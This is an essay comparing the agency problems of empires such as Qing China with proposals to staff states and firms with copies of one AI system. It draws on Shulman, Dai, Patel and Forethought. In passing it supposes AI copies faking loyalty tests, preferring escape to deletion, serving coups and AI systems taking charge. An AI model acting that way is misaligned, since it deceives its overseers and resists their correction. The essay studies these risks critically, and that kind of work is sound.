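# Copyable AI Agents with Fixed Goals and the Agency Problems of Empires

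## Why empires struggled to control their own officials

An agency problem is the loss that a person or organisation suffers because it must act through others who have their own aims and whom it cannot fully observe. Economists call the person or organisation the principal, and those who act for it agents. A landlord with a rent collector has an agency problem, and so does a company with a sales force, but few have had one on the scale that rulers of large empires did. An emperor could not personally collect taxes, judge lawsuits or hold frontier forts. He sent officials and soldiers, often weeks of travel away, and then had to find out what they had done. Finding this out is called monitoring, and it includes audits, inspections, informers and any other means by which a principal can learn how an agent behaved.

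Some writers on artificial intelligence have proposed that a state staffed by copies of a single AI system would avoid this problem, and might therefore last where human empires declined. Several different things went wrong with human officials, and whether these writers are right depends a good deal on what those things were.

A disloyal official serves himself, for example by pocketing part of the tax, selling a verdict or drawing pay for soldiers who do not exist. He needs no accomplices, and his aims need not have changed, since he may have wanted the money from his first day in the post. Drift, or value drift, is a change over time in what an agent, a lineage or an institution is trying to achieve. A corps of guards founded by men devoted to protecting the throne may, three generations later, care most about its own pensions, without any member having betrayed anyone. Factionalism occurs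 when a group of agents works together for an aim of its own against the rest of the organisation. Such a faction can do things that a disloyal official acting alone cannot, such as replace the ruler. These failures often occurred together, but a remedy for one could easily leave another untouched or make it worse.

### Sng's model of Qing China

The economist Tuan-Hwee Sng modeled disloyalty among officials in China under the Qing dynasty (1644–1911). In *Size and dynastic decline* (2014), he argued that China's size was one reason for its relative decline in the nineteenth century. An earlier draft, *Size and Dynastic Decline* (2011), lays out the model at length.

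The most important agent in this case is the county magistrate. China had about 1,500 magistrates, and each collected the land tax and judged lawsuits in a county that held, on average, slightly over 100,000 people in 1700 and nearly 300,000 by 1850. The court in Beijing knew what each county owed but could not keep track of what each household owed, so a magistrate who sent the full county quota on time could easily collect more and keep the difference. News also travelled slowly. When rebels took the city of Wuchang in 1853, the news took eight days to reach Beijing, about 1,000 kilometres away. Even a well-informed auditor could have trouble identifying theft, because conditions varied across the country. The court had to let magistrates add a surcharge to cover the cost of collecting the tax, and a reasonable surcharge differed from place to place, so a high one might be theft or an honest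 adjustment to local conditions.

In the model the ruler sets an official tax rate, τ, and the official adds a surcharge, θ, for himself. Only peasants pay the surcharge, because the gentry (holders of official degrees, many of them landowners) could complain to the court. The official picks θ to make this as large as possible:

$$\theta \cdot Y - q(\theta)\cdot U$$

Here Y is the peasants' total income, q(θ) is the probability that the ruler's review marks the official as corrupt, and U is the punishment. The more the official takes, the faster this probability rises. He therefore raises the surcharge until a little more extortion would add as much to his expected punishment as to his income, which happens where Y = q′(θ)·U.

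An empire's size affects extortion through q, the quality of the ruler's information. When that information is poor, extorting more raises an official's odds of being caught only slightly, so he extorts much more before the risk deters him.

The ruler also has to worry about revolt. Peasants rebel if their total burden, the ruler's tax τ plus the officials' surcharge θ, exceeds some limit r. The ruler takes this risk seriously because he hopes to pass the throne to his son. A magistrate has much less reason to, because he will not hold his post for long and his own extortion adds only a little to the risk of rebellion. The ruler therefore sets his own rate at r − θ, giving up a percentage point for each one that officials take. As a result, official taxes are low, but peasants still pay heavily. The bureaucracy is also small, because each additional official brings in less revenue and still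 needs supervision.

Sng's more surprising result is that economic growth can reduce the ruler's revenue. A richer country offers officials more to steal, so θ rises and τ has to fall. As an invented example, suppose that peasants revolt at a burden of 30 percent, that the risk of detection grows with the square of the surcharge, and that officials take 5 percent when the economy has size 10. The ruler can then tax at 25 percent and collect 2.5. At size 30, officials and the ruler each take 15 percent, and the ruler collects 4.5, his maximum. At size 50, officials take 25 percent and the ruler takes 5 percent, so he collects 2.5 again from a country five times as rich. If monitoring were half as effective, his revenue would peak at size 15 and fall to zero at size 30.

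Sng uses a simple calculation to show why a ruler may do better to let officials steal than to pay them enough to stay honest. An official who can extort $1,000 with a one-in-five chance of detection needs a wage above $4,000 to be better off honest. Harsher punishment can drive away honest officials, because reviews sometimes mark them as corrupt, and they will refuse to serve if the penalties are severe enough. As population grew and the work got heavier, the post became less attractive to them, so a ruler who wanted to keep them had to become more lenient. Sng thinks this may be why the later Qing emperors seemed so unwilling to deal with corruption as it worsened.

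### Distance, revenue and the comparison with Japan

If distance weakens monitoring, official taxes should be lower and the administration thinner far from the capital. Sng tested this with data on Chinese prefectures in 1820. Land tax per head and the number of counties per unit of area both fell with distance from Beijing, measured along the imperial postal routes. Both relationships were statistically significant at the 1 percent level after he controlled for population density. The result for counties held when he dropped every prefecture more than 2,000 kilometres away, about a third of them. To check whether the Qing had simply inherited the pattern of counties from earlier dynasties, he also tried distance from Kaifeng and Nanjing, two earlier capitals, and found no comparable pattern. This is decent evidence that the state got weaker with distance from its own capital. It is less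 direct evidence of disloyalty, because Sng had data on where the state taxed and posted officials but not on how much the officials stole in each place.

The figures on theft itself are rougher. Sng cites an estimate by the historian Zhang that an average magistrate in the early nineteenth century illegally took in about 30,000 taels of silver a year, compared with a regular salary of 45 to 80 taels and an official supplement of 400 to 2,259. For 1,500 magistrates, that comes to 45 million taels a year, more than the roughly 40 million in tax silver that reached the treasury each year in the 1840s. Sng acknowledges that the accuracy of such estimates is open to question. Even if the true total were half as large, magistrates would have taken more than half as much silver as the treasury received in taxes.

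He also rebuilt the dynasty's tax revenue over two centuries. In 1685 it would have fed and clothed 9.6 percent of the population; in 1753, 5.4 percent; in 1848, 2.3 percent. Revenue started to fall early in the eighteenth century, before the supposedly weak emperors of the early nineteenth, Jiaqing and Daoguang, were born. Classical Chinese historians attributed the decline to the ruling class's gradual loss of moral vigour, but given this timing, at least some of that apparent drift was probably ordinary disloyalty that grew along with the economy.

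I would not lean too hard on the revenue series, though.

The tax on a plot of land was a fixed sum of silver that hardly changed over the dynasty, so the real rate fell for much of the eighteenth century as prices rose. This could be because rulers were afraid to ask for more, but inertia would also explain it.

Sng and a fellow economist, Chiaki Moriguchi, compared Qing China with Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed from Edo (now Tokyo). They found that the Chinese state taxed less and provided fewer local public goods per head. On the eve of the Opium War of 1839–42, China's revenue was at most 2 percent of national income, while the comparable figure for the shogunate was above 15 percent. The comparison weakens two other explanations historians have given for China's light taxes, a lack of foreign rivals and the Confucian ideal of benevolent rule, because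 Tokugawa Japan was also at peace and shared that ideal. But it covers only two countries, and they differed in more than size. Japanese villages, for instance, paid their tax collectively, which gave magistrates fewer chances to extort money from individual households.

Petitions illustrate the effect of scale. China and Japan both let commoners complain to the ruler about abusive officials, a practice China had invented. In *The Size of Polities in Historical Political Economy*, Moriguchi and Sng (2022) recount how the Qing emperors Qianlong and Jiaqing each encouraged petitions on taking the throne, then backed out when huge numbers of complaints arrived. There were more than one court could read. In Japan the volume stayed manageable, and the shogunate regularly punished both corrupt officials and petitioners who had made false claims.

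### Rulers who could not bind themselves

*The Paradox of Power* (Ma and Rubin, 2018) attributes part of the problem to the ruler rather than his agents. Because no law bound the emperor, he could pay a magistrate well and then confiscate the money the next time he needed funds for a war. The magistrate knew this, so a high official wage was worth less to him than it looked. He could believe a promise to leave his wealth alone only if the emperor had no way to find it.

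Ma and Rubin conclude that an absolute ruler may do best to deliberately keep his administration weak. He pays low wages, asks for low taxes, and lets officials collect a hidden income that he cannot easily seize, so extortion becomes part of their pay. Sng attributes the ruler's poor monitoring to the size of the country. Ma and Rubin argue that he may also prefer to monitor badly, because ignorance is the only way he can commit to leaving his officials' income alone. Both accounts probably apply to the Qing. But better surveillance would have helped much less with the problem Ma and Rubin describe, since an emperor who could see every official's wealth would also have been able to take it.

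They also quote the seventeenth-century scholar Huang Zongxi, who noticed that reformers kept abolishing irregular fees by folding them into the official tax, and that new irregular fees then appeared on top of the higher tax. Each reform had relied on a promise that nobody could make the government keep.

### Factions, and the remedies rulers tried

Besides losing money to corrupt magistrates, an emperor could be deposed by an organised elite. Wang (2022), in *The Rise and Fall of Imperial China*, traced the fates of almost 300 emperors over two thousand years and calculated a hundred-year moving average of the probability that elites would depose the emperor. The probability rose to almost 50 percent late in the Tang dynasty (618–907), when coups toppled five of twelve emperors. It was much lower from the Song dynasty (which began in 960) onward, and by the eighteenth century the average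 reign had reached almost 20 years.

Wang attributes the change to the structure of the elite. Several hundred noble clans, linked by marriage, dominated Tang government and could act together. A rebellion in the late ninth century killed them off, and the Song emperors expanded the civil service examinations to replace them with men from scattered local families who had few links to each other. The emperors then worked to keep the elite divided. When Emperor Shenzong backed a group of reformers in the eleventh century, his minister Zeng Gongliang advised him to "have people of different opinions stirring each other up", and Shenzong kept the reformers' opponents in office. This strengthened his hold over the elite but weakened the reform. Wang calls this the sovereign's dilemma, because an elite united enough to strengthen the state is also united enough to overthrow its ruler. By his figures,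 taxation fell from over 15 percent of the economy in the early Song to almost 1 percent under the Qing. It is hard to say how much the examinations contributed to the emperors' new safety, because the rebellion had already destroyed the clans that used to depose them.

Other ways of securing loyalty each created their own problems. Chinese emperors moved officials to a new post every three to five years and barred them from serving in their home counties, so that nobody could build a local following. As a result, magistrates knew little about the place they governed, relied on local clerks who never left, and had only a few years to enrich themselves. From the ninth century on, Muslim rulers bought or seized boys from abroad and raised them as slave soldiers with no family or tribe to favour, but these soldiers could still act together in their own interests. In Egypt the Mamluks took over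 the state in 1250. The Ottoman Janissaries, whom the early sultans had largely kept from marrying, later won places in the corps for their sons, and in 1622 they deposed and killed Sultan Osman II. Eunuchs seemed safe as palace servants because they could have no children to put on the throne, yet in the late Tang they commanded the palace army and used it to choose emperors. The Chinese examinations selected men largely by merit and kept the local gentry from forming a new aristocracy, but Wang notes that the families that succeeded in them used their influence to lobby for local autonomy and resist higher central taxes.

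### Weights, instances and copies

Some writers would replace the magistrate with a trained AI model. Models differ mostly in their weights, the stored numbers that determine how a model responds to its input. Large models have many billions of them. Developers set the weights through training rather than by hand. They run the model on huge amounts of text and on tasks whose results can be scored, and after each round a program adjusts the weights slightly to make better-scoring responses more likely.

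A trained model's weights are stored in computer files. An operator can copy the model without repeating the training by copying these files and loading them onto other processors, along with the software that runs them. An empire that wanted a second capable magistrate had to raise and educate another person, who would turn out differently.

An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own task, inputs and memory. Operators can run thousands at once, and many instances can share one loaded set of weights, so the number of instances need not match the number of machines. Each instance also has a context, which is the instructions, conversation and notes available to it while it works. If one instance is auditing a tax office and another is negotiating with a supplier, their different contexts are enough to make them respond differently, even though they have the same weights. In most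 current systems, the weights don't change during use, so whatever an instance learns goes into its context or into notes that it saves and rereads later, and is lost if someone deletes them.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a much smaller set of examples, to change its skills, its manner or what it tends to pursue. Unlike a new instruction in the context, it changes the model's weights. This produces a new set of files alongside the old one, and instances running on the old files keep using the old weights until someone replaces them.

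## The argument that copies would make loyal officials

Suppose the Qing court could have filled all 1,500 county magistracies with instances of one AI model, after checking that the model's goal was to send in the tax and keep nothing for itself. Several writers have argued that an organisation run this way could grow far larger than a human one, and some think it could last for millions of years. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion.

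1. Empires decayed largely because their officials and soldiers had goals that differed from the ruler's.
2. A copy of an AI system has the same goal as the original.
3. Somebody can verify that the copies share this goal.
4. The copies can keep the goal over time.

A power that used such copies as its officials and soldiers would therefore escape this kind of decay.

For this argument, two agents have the same goal if they rank outcomes in the same order. Two magistrates who both want to get rich do not have the same goal, because each prefers the outcome in which he gets the silver.

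If copies share a goal but nobody can check what it is, a ruler might appoint 1,500 copies of an embezzler. If he can check the goal but it does not last, the copies may become like the palace guards who came to care mostly about their pensions. If empires fell mainly for other reasons, such as drought or better-armed neighbours, loyal officials would not have saved them.

### Shulman's staffing procedure

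An early version of the argument, in Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), concerned hypothetical software that mimics a particular person's brain closely enough to do that person's work. An operator could copy, save or delete such an emulation like any other program. Shulman expected competition to favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members would each accept deletion to serve the group's aims.

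Shulman's first reason was productivity. An employer could save an emulation when it was rested and alert, start a copy whenever a short job came in, and delete the copy afterwards. The same technique would produce workers with known loyalties, and he described how a government could use it to staff an "ideologically uniform military, bureaucracy, and police force".

The government begins with a saved state of one emulation. To guard against disloyalty, examiners run copies of it through psychological tests and staged situations, and watch the software itself as it runs. The court in Beijing had to judge a magistrate's honesty from his conduct in office, and whatever it learned applied only to him. An examiner with a saved state could put a hundred copies in charge of simulated counties and offer each copy a different bribe. The results would apply to every later copy too, since all of them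 would start with the same motives.

Once the saved state has passed its tests, the government copies it into as many posts as it needs to fill, so every official is equally well tested. Copying should also make factions less likely because, unlike the Tang clans or the Janissaries, two copies in neighbouring offices start with the same aims as the rest of the service. But Song emperors valued disagreement among their officials as a protection, and a service of copies gives that up. If the saved state had a hostile aim that the tests missed, every official would have it.

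Each copy then works for only a short time. Copies that have different experiences may come to value different things, and a short term leaves less time for this and for plotting. Like the rotation of Chinese magistrates, this practice loses local knowledge, but here the government loses everything an emulation learned on the job when it deletes it. Shulman's remedy, suggested in a discussion of productivity, is to let the emulation learn what the job requires, save it again, and make the working copies from this newer state. But the newer state has not passed the tests, so somebody would have to test it again or assume that learning the job had not changed its loyalties.

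At the end of the term, the government deletes the copy and starts a fresh one from the same saved state. Drift can't build up over generations, because an official who starts in the two-hundredth year has the same memories and motives as one who started in the first. Restarting does much less to prevent disloyalty, because every fresh copy has any flaw that the tests missed.

The procedure also depends on emulations that accept deletion, and one that cares about its own survival would rather escape. Shulman thought some people already had suitable views. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned toward the view that a person survives if a machine destroys his body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought he dies. Shulman acknowledged that the question was about a person's own continuation, not about sibling copies who carry on in his place.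 Others might see deletion as death but accept it for a cause, as soldiers do. The examiners would also have to test for willingness to be deleted, and an emulation that wanted the job would have a reason to fake it.

Shulman imagined that a government might run up to one copy for each of its other residents, which would allow extremely detailed surveillance. The government could use the copies to ban weapons of mass destruction, uphold a liberal democratic constitution or establish permanent totalitarian rule. The procedure works equally well for any of these goals because it preserves whatever loyalties the saved state has.

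### From copied people to automated firms

Shulman needed self-sacrificing emulations because copies of people inherit human self-interest. A designed AI system might not have any. Sotala (2012) used the economist Mancur Olson's work on public goods to explain why this would matter in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*. When everyone in a group benefits from a result whether or not they helped, each member has a reason to leave the work to others. The problem is worse in a large group, where one person's contribution hardly affects the result. Small groups therefore organise more easily, and one that forms inside a large organisation can use it for its own purposes. Sotala listed this, along with the loss of efficiency as organisations grow, as possibly the greatest weakness of human organisations compared with digital minds.

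Minds without self-interest could cooperate without a system for punishing defectors. Sotala added the condition that designers must be able to understand and modify minds fairly easily. Copying alone does not remove self-interest from a system that has it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar point in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about what might follow if machines became much more intelligent than people. He was asking whether one AI project could pull far ahead of the others. Human organisations become less efficient as they grow, and their employees leak secrets. The components of an AI system need not have preferences of their own, so a rival might find no resentful employee to bribe. Bostrom thought that these "perfectly loyal parts" would help such a system to pursue a secret plan over a long period.

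Wei Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, turned this into an argument about the size of firms and states. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do more or less any task as well as a person. In many industries a bigger company is more efficient because it spreads its fixed costs over more sales. Dai's explanation for why companies still stop growing was that the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number. Much of this cost comes from differences in what people want. For example, companies pay for audits, and they lose deals because one side knows something the other does not. If all the workers were AGIs that tried to do what the chief executive wanted, almost all of these costs would disappear. The AGIs could be copies of one system that tries to do what a particular person wants, and would not need a written-out goal.

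Suppose that each worker produces 10 and that coordinating *n* workers costs *n*²/100. The firm's surplus is largest with 500 workers, who produce 5,000, half of which goes to coordination. If copies cut the cost of coordination by nine-tenths, the best size rises to 5,000 workers and the surplus rises from 2,500 to 25,000. The firm still has a best size because the remaining cost grows faster than output. Dai went further. He saw no reason, on grounds of efficiency alone, why copies of one AGI should not run an entire economy, and he thought that some countries might nationalise everything and try it to outcompete the rest.

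Patel (2025), in *What fully automated firms will look like*, imagined the same change at Google. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, cannot personally oversee 200,000 employees. Copies of an "AI Sundar" could replace all 30,000 middle managers, review every change to the company's software and handle every negotiation. Patel wrote that the company would then avoid the principal-agent problem in which employees pursue something other than its profits. He was only 25 percent sure that automated firms would work roughly as he described.

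Unlike Shulman's bureaucracy, Patel's firm has its copies send what they learn to a central system, which absorbs it and produces new copies. This solves the problem of officials who never learn their jobs, but the original keeps changing. A government that followed Shulman would return to a fixed saved state after every term, which Patel's firm could do only if somebody had kept an old state.

Employers would probably copy a capable system whether or not they cared about loyalty. *AGIs as collectives* points out that copying is an obvious way to get more work out of a trained system. The essay also allows that members of the resulting group might pursue different goals, even if they started out identical.

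### Whose goal the copies serve

The argument also depends on whom the copies are loyal to. The principal could be a human ruler, a written charter, or an AI system with its own goal, and the copies solve a somewhat different problem in each case.

If the ruler is human, the copies replace people who might have disobeyed. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, regards this as a danger. Its paper *AI-Enabled Coups* begins by observing that even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and a workforce, which spreads power through society. AI systems loyal to one person would end that dependence. *Extreme power concentration*, an essay on the same danger, mentions soldiers who could refuse orders and officials who could carry them out slowly. Its author assumes that developers will have more or less solved how to make AI systems do what their operators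 want, and concedes that this is a lot to assume.

The disobedience that weakened emperors sometimes also protected their subjects. A magistrate who delays sensible orders is a nuisance, but he may save thousands of lives by delaying an order to starve the county. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* says that an AI system perfectly loyal to someone staging a coup would be a catastrophe.

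Obedient copies also don't keep the ruler himself from changing. If he becomes paranoid at seventy, they will carry out paranoid orders, and when he dies, somebody else will inherit them. *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) discusses this problem while arguing more broadly that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that last for millions of years. The full text, Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), cites conflicting evidence on how much succession matters. The economist Bryan Caplan thought succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China, but an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg indicated that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if he did not age. Both could be right if most dictators lose power for other reasons and the few who rule until they die are succeeded by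 people with different ideas.

One way to solve the succession problem is to copy the ruler. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind, or training an AGI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. MacAskill thinks that such a regime could continue indefinitely if nobody outside interfered. But the copies might not be loyal. Finnveden and colleagues observe that human goals often refer to the person who holds them, so copies of one person could come into conflict, each pursuing its own happiness. If each copy of Stalin wanted to be in charge, the Politburo would have serious factional conflict.

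The principal could also be an AI system with a goal of its own. This is closest to what Bostrom had in mind, with the parts serving the whole and no human at the top. Even if such a system had very little trouble with its own agents, humans could still find it very hard to control. Patel noticed a version of this problem in his automated company, where the AI managers would know everything about the business and the shareholders would know as little as they do now, so the agency problem between them would get worse. For humanity as a whole, the equivalent is a failure of alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Finnveden and colleagues expect that if alignment fails, AI systems with unintended goals will probably end up in charge. They do not try to settle whether those systems could build stable institutions of their own.

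A written charter avoids two problems with human officials, who age and may promote their relatives. MacAskill describes how a dominant power could entrench a charter by training an AGI to understand a constitution and have the goal of enforcing it. The power would then give the AGI control of the country, or design the country's military and police systems to obey the constitution. It would also store the AGI's weights in several places. Because later versions would keep learning, it would periodically reload the original to check that their goals had not changed. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton, who helped to write and defend the American constitution, to ask them what it means.

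Somebody still has to decide what a charter requires in situations its drafters never imagined, such as what counts as preserving democracy when most voters are software. Finnveden and colleagues compare two ways to do this. Each official could hold the charter's goals directly, and inspectors would have to check that the official's understanding of the charter had not changed. Or a central interpreter could decide what the charter means, and officials would try to do what the interpreter wanted. Inspectors would then check that each official could predict the interpreter's answers well enough and was motivated to follow them.

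For complicated goals, they prefer the central interpreter. Inspectors can check officials against its definite answers, and officials who are unsure can ask it. If each official held the goals separately, they might develop slightly different versions and fight over them. Because a central interpreter is also a single point of failure, they suggest using several, which would settle their disagreements before anyone acted. The officials need not share the charter's goals. They only have to obey the interpreters, which can be restored from storage, as magistrates were supposed to obey their ruler.

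A charter could also help with the problem Ma and Rubin identified, which is that a Chinese emperor could not credibly promise to leave his officials' wealth alone. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that people who disagree could build AI systems that embody a compromise and give them enough military power to enforce it. An emperor who handed enforcement to such a system could have made credible promises. Copies that obeyed the emperor personally would have made his promises less credible, because his subjects would have known that he could break them more easily.

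Shulman had proposed something similar for treaties between countries that distrust each other. Teams with copies from each side would inspect both countries and raise the alarm about violations. Operators would regularly return the inspectors to their saved states, so that neither side could use what the inspectors had seen to plan an attack.

### Larger organisations and permanent ones

Dai and Patel make the fairly weak claim that copies would make larger organisations workable. Finnveden and colleagues and MacAskill make the much stronger claim that a dominant power need not decline from within. The weaker claim could easily be true even if the stronger one is false.

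For organisations to grow, the copies only have to be more loyal than the people they replace, or cheaper to supervise. They also don't have to stay loyal forever. A company whose copies drifted from their goals after thirty years would still have spent those years at a size that no human company could manage, and it would probably have replaced the model several times by then.

Permanence requires a very low risk of internal breakdown. A state with a 1 percent chance of breaking down from within each year has a 37 percent chance of lasting a century and almost no chance of lasting a thousand years. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the annual risk would have to average below about one in 1.4 million. Replacing officials with fresh copies could greatly reduce the risk that builds up during their service, but it would not reduce the risk that comes from the saved version itself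 or from whoever decides which version to load.

States have also collapsed for reasons other than disloyal agents. Finnveden and colleagues discuss four sources of past instability: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technologies that favour new values, and internal rebellion. They divide rebellions into those that the state's essential supporters, such as the army, start or allow, and those that succeed despite these supporters' resistance. Loyal copies would prevent the first kind, but to be safe from the second, a state would also need to be far stronger than its population. Their claim about millions of years therefore assumes an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance. The Qing did not have such dominance in 1839. Honest magistrates would have given them more money for ships but would not have removed the threat from the British navy.

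The authors consider the arguments that an institution could preserve a record of its values, and that a dominant one could survive disasters and rivals, to be solid. They are less sure that AI systems could acquire the right goals and keep them, because they cannot identify and rule out every possible source of drift. They still think it more likely than not that, leaving aside encounters with alien civilisations, a society could remain stable for a trillion years, but they say little about how likely anyone is to attempt this.

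They are most confident about a civilisation that stays on Earth for millions of years, because it could survive without further progress. An institution sufficiently afraid of drift could avoid decline partly by stopping its AI systems from studying new philosophical ideas, and perhaps by halting technological change altogether, so that it never faced a question it could not answer from its original values.

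Even perfect loyalty would not keep such a power from making mistakes. Patel doubts that one giant company would inevitably take over the economy, because a company that grows too large can carry out its plans efficiently even as they become less suited to the outside world. A company in a market eventually learns of the error from falling profits, but a power that had eliminated all its rivals would have no competitor whose success could show it that something was wrong.

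## When identical programs have identical goals

Premise 2 is that a copy of an AI system has the same goal as the original. The premise conflates copy fidelity with goal identity, but it is easy to accept because a perfect copy has everything the original has. Copy fidelity is how exactly a copy reproduces the stored original, bit for bit. Goal identity means that the copy and the original rank outcomes in the same order. An operator who copies files carefully gets copy fidelity, but whether he also gets goal identity depends on what the goal is.

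Keeping copies accurate takes few resources. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* points out that when an operator stores the same data several times, the chance that random damage changes the majority version falls exponentially with the number of copies. If each of three files has a one-in-a-thousand chance of an error at a given position, and the errors are independent, the majority will be wrong there about three times in a million.

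Whether copies share goals also depends on what the copying process copies. *What If Everyone Was A Clone?*, a speculative essay about a humanity that reproduces by cloning, imagines clans of clones with deep loyalty to one another, but it predicts considerable disagreement within each clan about politics and religion because people inherit such values only weakly. A copied AI model starts out much closer to its original than a clone does, since its weights already contain the results of training. Even so, the copy and the original can have different goals as soon as the copy starts running.

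### Goals that refer to their holder

Suppose every copy of a program stores the same goal, "that I survive". In a northern office "I" means the northern copy, and in a southern office it means the southern one. A goal that refers to its holder in this way is agent-relative. An agent-neutral goal, such as "that the canal gets built", specifies the same outcome whoever holds it.

Philosophers developed this distinction to sort moral theories and reasons for action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* traces the terms to Derek Parfit, who called a moral theory agent-neutral if it gives everyone common aims and agent-relative if it gives different people different ones. Egoism, the theory that each person should promote his own welfare, is agent-relative because people who all accept it still have different aims. Thomas Nagel's test is to write out the general principle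 behind a reason and see whether it has to mention the person who has the reason. If it does, the reason is agent-relative. Someone who phones a friend because the call will make somebody happy has an agent-neutral reason. If he phones because it will make *his* friend happy, his reason is agent-relative, since the principle has to mention him.

The same test works for a program. We can write its goal as a function *u*(*x*, *i*), which scores an outcome *x* for the copy *i* that holds the goal. Copying preserves *u*, but copies 1 and 2 have the same goal only if *u*(*x*, 1) and *u*(*x*, 2) rank all outcomes in the same order. An agent-neutral goal guarantees this because its score does not depend on *i*.

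Agent-relative goals need not be selfish. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological ethics* gives the example of a morality that requires me to care for my family and you to care for yours. A governor whose goal is to protect the people of "my province" may want nothing for himself and still go to war with an identical governor over a river. A selfish goal can also become agent-neutral if a name replaces the pronoun, so copies of Stalin would stop being rivals if they all wanted the original Stalin to rule.

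Some agent-relative goals restrain their holders without setting them against each other. A copy with the goal "that I never lie to the court" will not lie even to stop five other copies from lying. An operator might well prefer this goal to an agent-neutral goal of minimising lies, which could lead the copy to lie in that case. Premise 2 therefore fails for agent-relative goals in general, but this is dangerous only where the copies' separate aims compete.

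### Two copies in two provinces

Suppose two copies of one system govern neighbouring provinces, and each controls 100 units of grain, silver and soldiers. Either can seize territory from the other. The one that does so gains 30 units and the other loses 50, because the fighting destroys some of the resources. The table lists the north's holdings first, then the south's.

| | South holds back | South seizes |
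|---|---|---|
| **North holds back** | 100 / 100 | 50 / 130 |
| **North seizes** | 130 / 50 | 80 / 80 |

If each copy wants "the most for me", the northern copy does better by seizing, whether or not the southern one does. It gets 130 instead of 100 if the south holds back, and 80 instead of 50 if the south seizes. The south is in the same position, so both seize and each gets 80. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by acting against the other, although both would do better if neither did. Even though the copies run identical programs, the outcome the north likes most is the one the south likes least.

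If both copies want the largest total, neither has a reason to seize. The total is 200 units when both hold back, 180 when one seizes and 160 when both do, so seizing lowers it by 20 whatever the other copy does. The copies also do not have to trust each other. If a fault made the southern copy attack, the northern one would still not seize, since that would reduce the total from 180 to 160. If seizing gained 60 units and lost only 50, the northern copy would seize, and the southern copy would have no reason to resist.

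Real agents may have a mixture of the two goals. Forethought's warning that copied humans could come into conflict rests on the claim that human goals are partly agent-relative. Suppose each governor values a unit held by its neighbour at a fraction *a* of a unit of its own. Seizing is then worth 30 − 50*a*, which is positive only if *a* is below 0.6. At 0.7, each copy would still rather be the seizer than the victim, but it prefers 100/100 to either, so neither attacks. The copies in this example can therefore stay at peace without fully sharing a goal. But if the seizer's gain rises from 30 to 45 units, the threshold rises to 0.9, and copies at 0.7 attack each other. A governor that passed many tests with small temptations could therefore still fail with a large one.

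Forethought suggests that designers could modify emulated people to serve the main goal more wholeheartedly, or make up for their remaining self-interest with strong institutional control. The second remedy brings back much of the supervision that copies were supposed to make unnecessary. Forethought is more hopeful about newly designed systems, which need not inherit human self-interest. But a developer who trained a system to collect taxes by scoring its results might give it either the goal "that the tax arrives" or the goal "that I score well". A single instance might behave the same way with either goal, but two instances competing for credit would behave differently depending on which goal they had.

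### Why a selfish original might want unselfish copies

An emulation that cares only about itself might still want its copies to care about each other. Shulman imagines an emulation, A, that cares about its own future selves, including its "copy-descendants", but not about its "copy-siblings", meaning copies of the same ancestor. Suppose A creates B and C and cares equally about them. A will probably get more of what it wants if B and C also care equally about one another. In the province example, an original that is about to become both governors adds up their holdings, so it prefers 100/100. If B and C inherit only its concern for their own futures, they will seize from each other and end up with 80/80.

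The argument works only if A regards both copies as its future. Shulman draws here on Parfit, who thought that what matters in survival is Relation R rather than being the same person. Relation R consists of psychological connectedness, meaning direct links such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention, and psychological continuity, meaning overlapping chains of strong connectedness. B and C both have this relation to A. They are not related to each other in the same way, because C won't remember anything that happens to B after the split. If B keeps A's concern for its own future unchanged, that concern covers B's later selves but not C.

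Shulman notes that some views of identity put more weight on psychological similarity. On such a view, losing an emulation and replacing it with a copy made the night before might be no worse than forgetting a night of drinking. An emulation that held this view might care about a sibling nearly as much as about itself, at least while they remained alike.

A would do best to change its motives before the split, perhaps with the kind of training experiments that Shulman expects emulations to use to raise their productivity. After the split, a selfish B would like C to become considerate but would lose by changing first, since a considerate governor beside a selfish one ends up with 50. Another problem arises if A keeps working as a third governor, because it would have a reason to make B and C care about A but no similar reason to give up its own self-interest.

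### Selfish copies that think alike

Without this change, both governors still want the most for themselves, but they might hold back anyway. Each knows that the other is running the same program on the same problem, so it can expect the other to reach the same decision. That leaves only 100/100 and 80/80 as possible outcomes, and both prefer 100/100. Philosophers call this case the twin prisoner's dilemma.

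The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had proposed that people could reason this way. In *Metamagical Themas* (1985), he compared the problem to long division. Two pupils in different states who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, though neither influences the other. If reasoning alone determines an answer to the dilemma, every good reasoner will reach it, so each should ask which answer would be best if everyone gave it. Hofstadter called players superrational if they reason like this and rely on one another to do so. Fourny (2017) describes superrationality as reasoning only along the diagonal of the payoff table, where both players make the same choice. He also notes that Hofstadter defined it for symmetric games.

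Hofstadter tried the dilemma on twenty friends, pairing each friend's choice with every other friend's. Each would have earned $57 if all had cooperated and $19 if all had defected. Fourteen defected and got $43 each, while the six who cooperated got $15 each. Some of the six had not followed his reasoning. One tossed a coin, and another did not want an international journal to record him as a defector. The friends were only clever people facing the same letter, so their defections are weak evidence of what exact copies would do.

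Similarity can also spread distrust. In another game Hofstadter discusses, twenty people each have a button. Anyone who presses it gets $100. If nobody presses, everyone gets $1,000, but if anybody does, those who held back get nothing. A player who suspects that one of the others might waver begins to waver himself, realises that the others are probably wavering for the same reason, and presses. Hofstadter called this "reverberant doubt" and thought that cleverer players would give in to it faster. In a service of 1,500 identical magistrates, all of them could have the same initial doubt.

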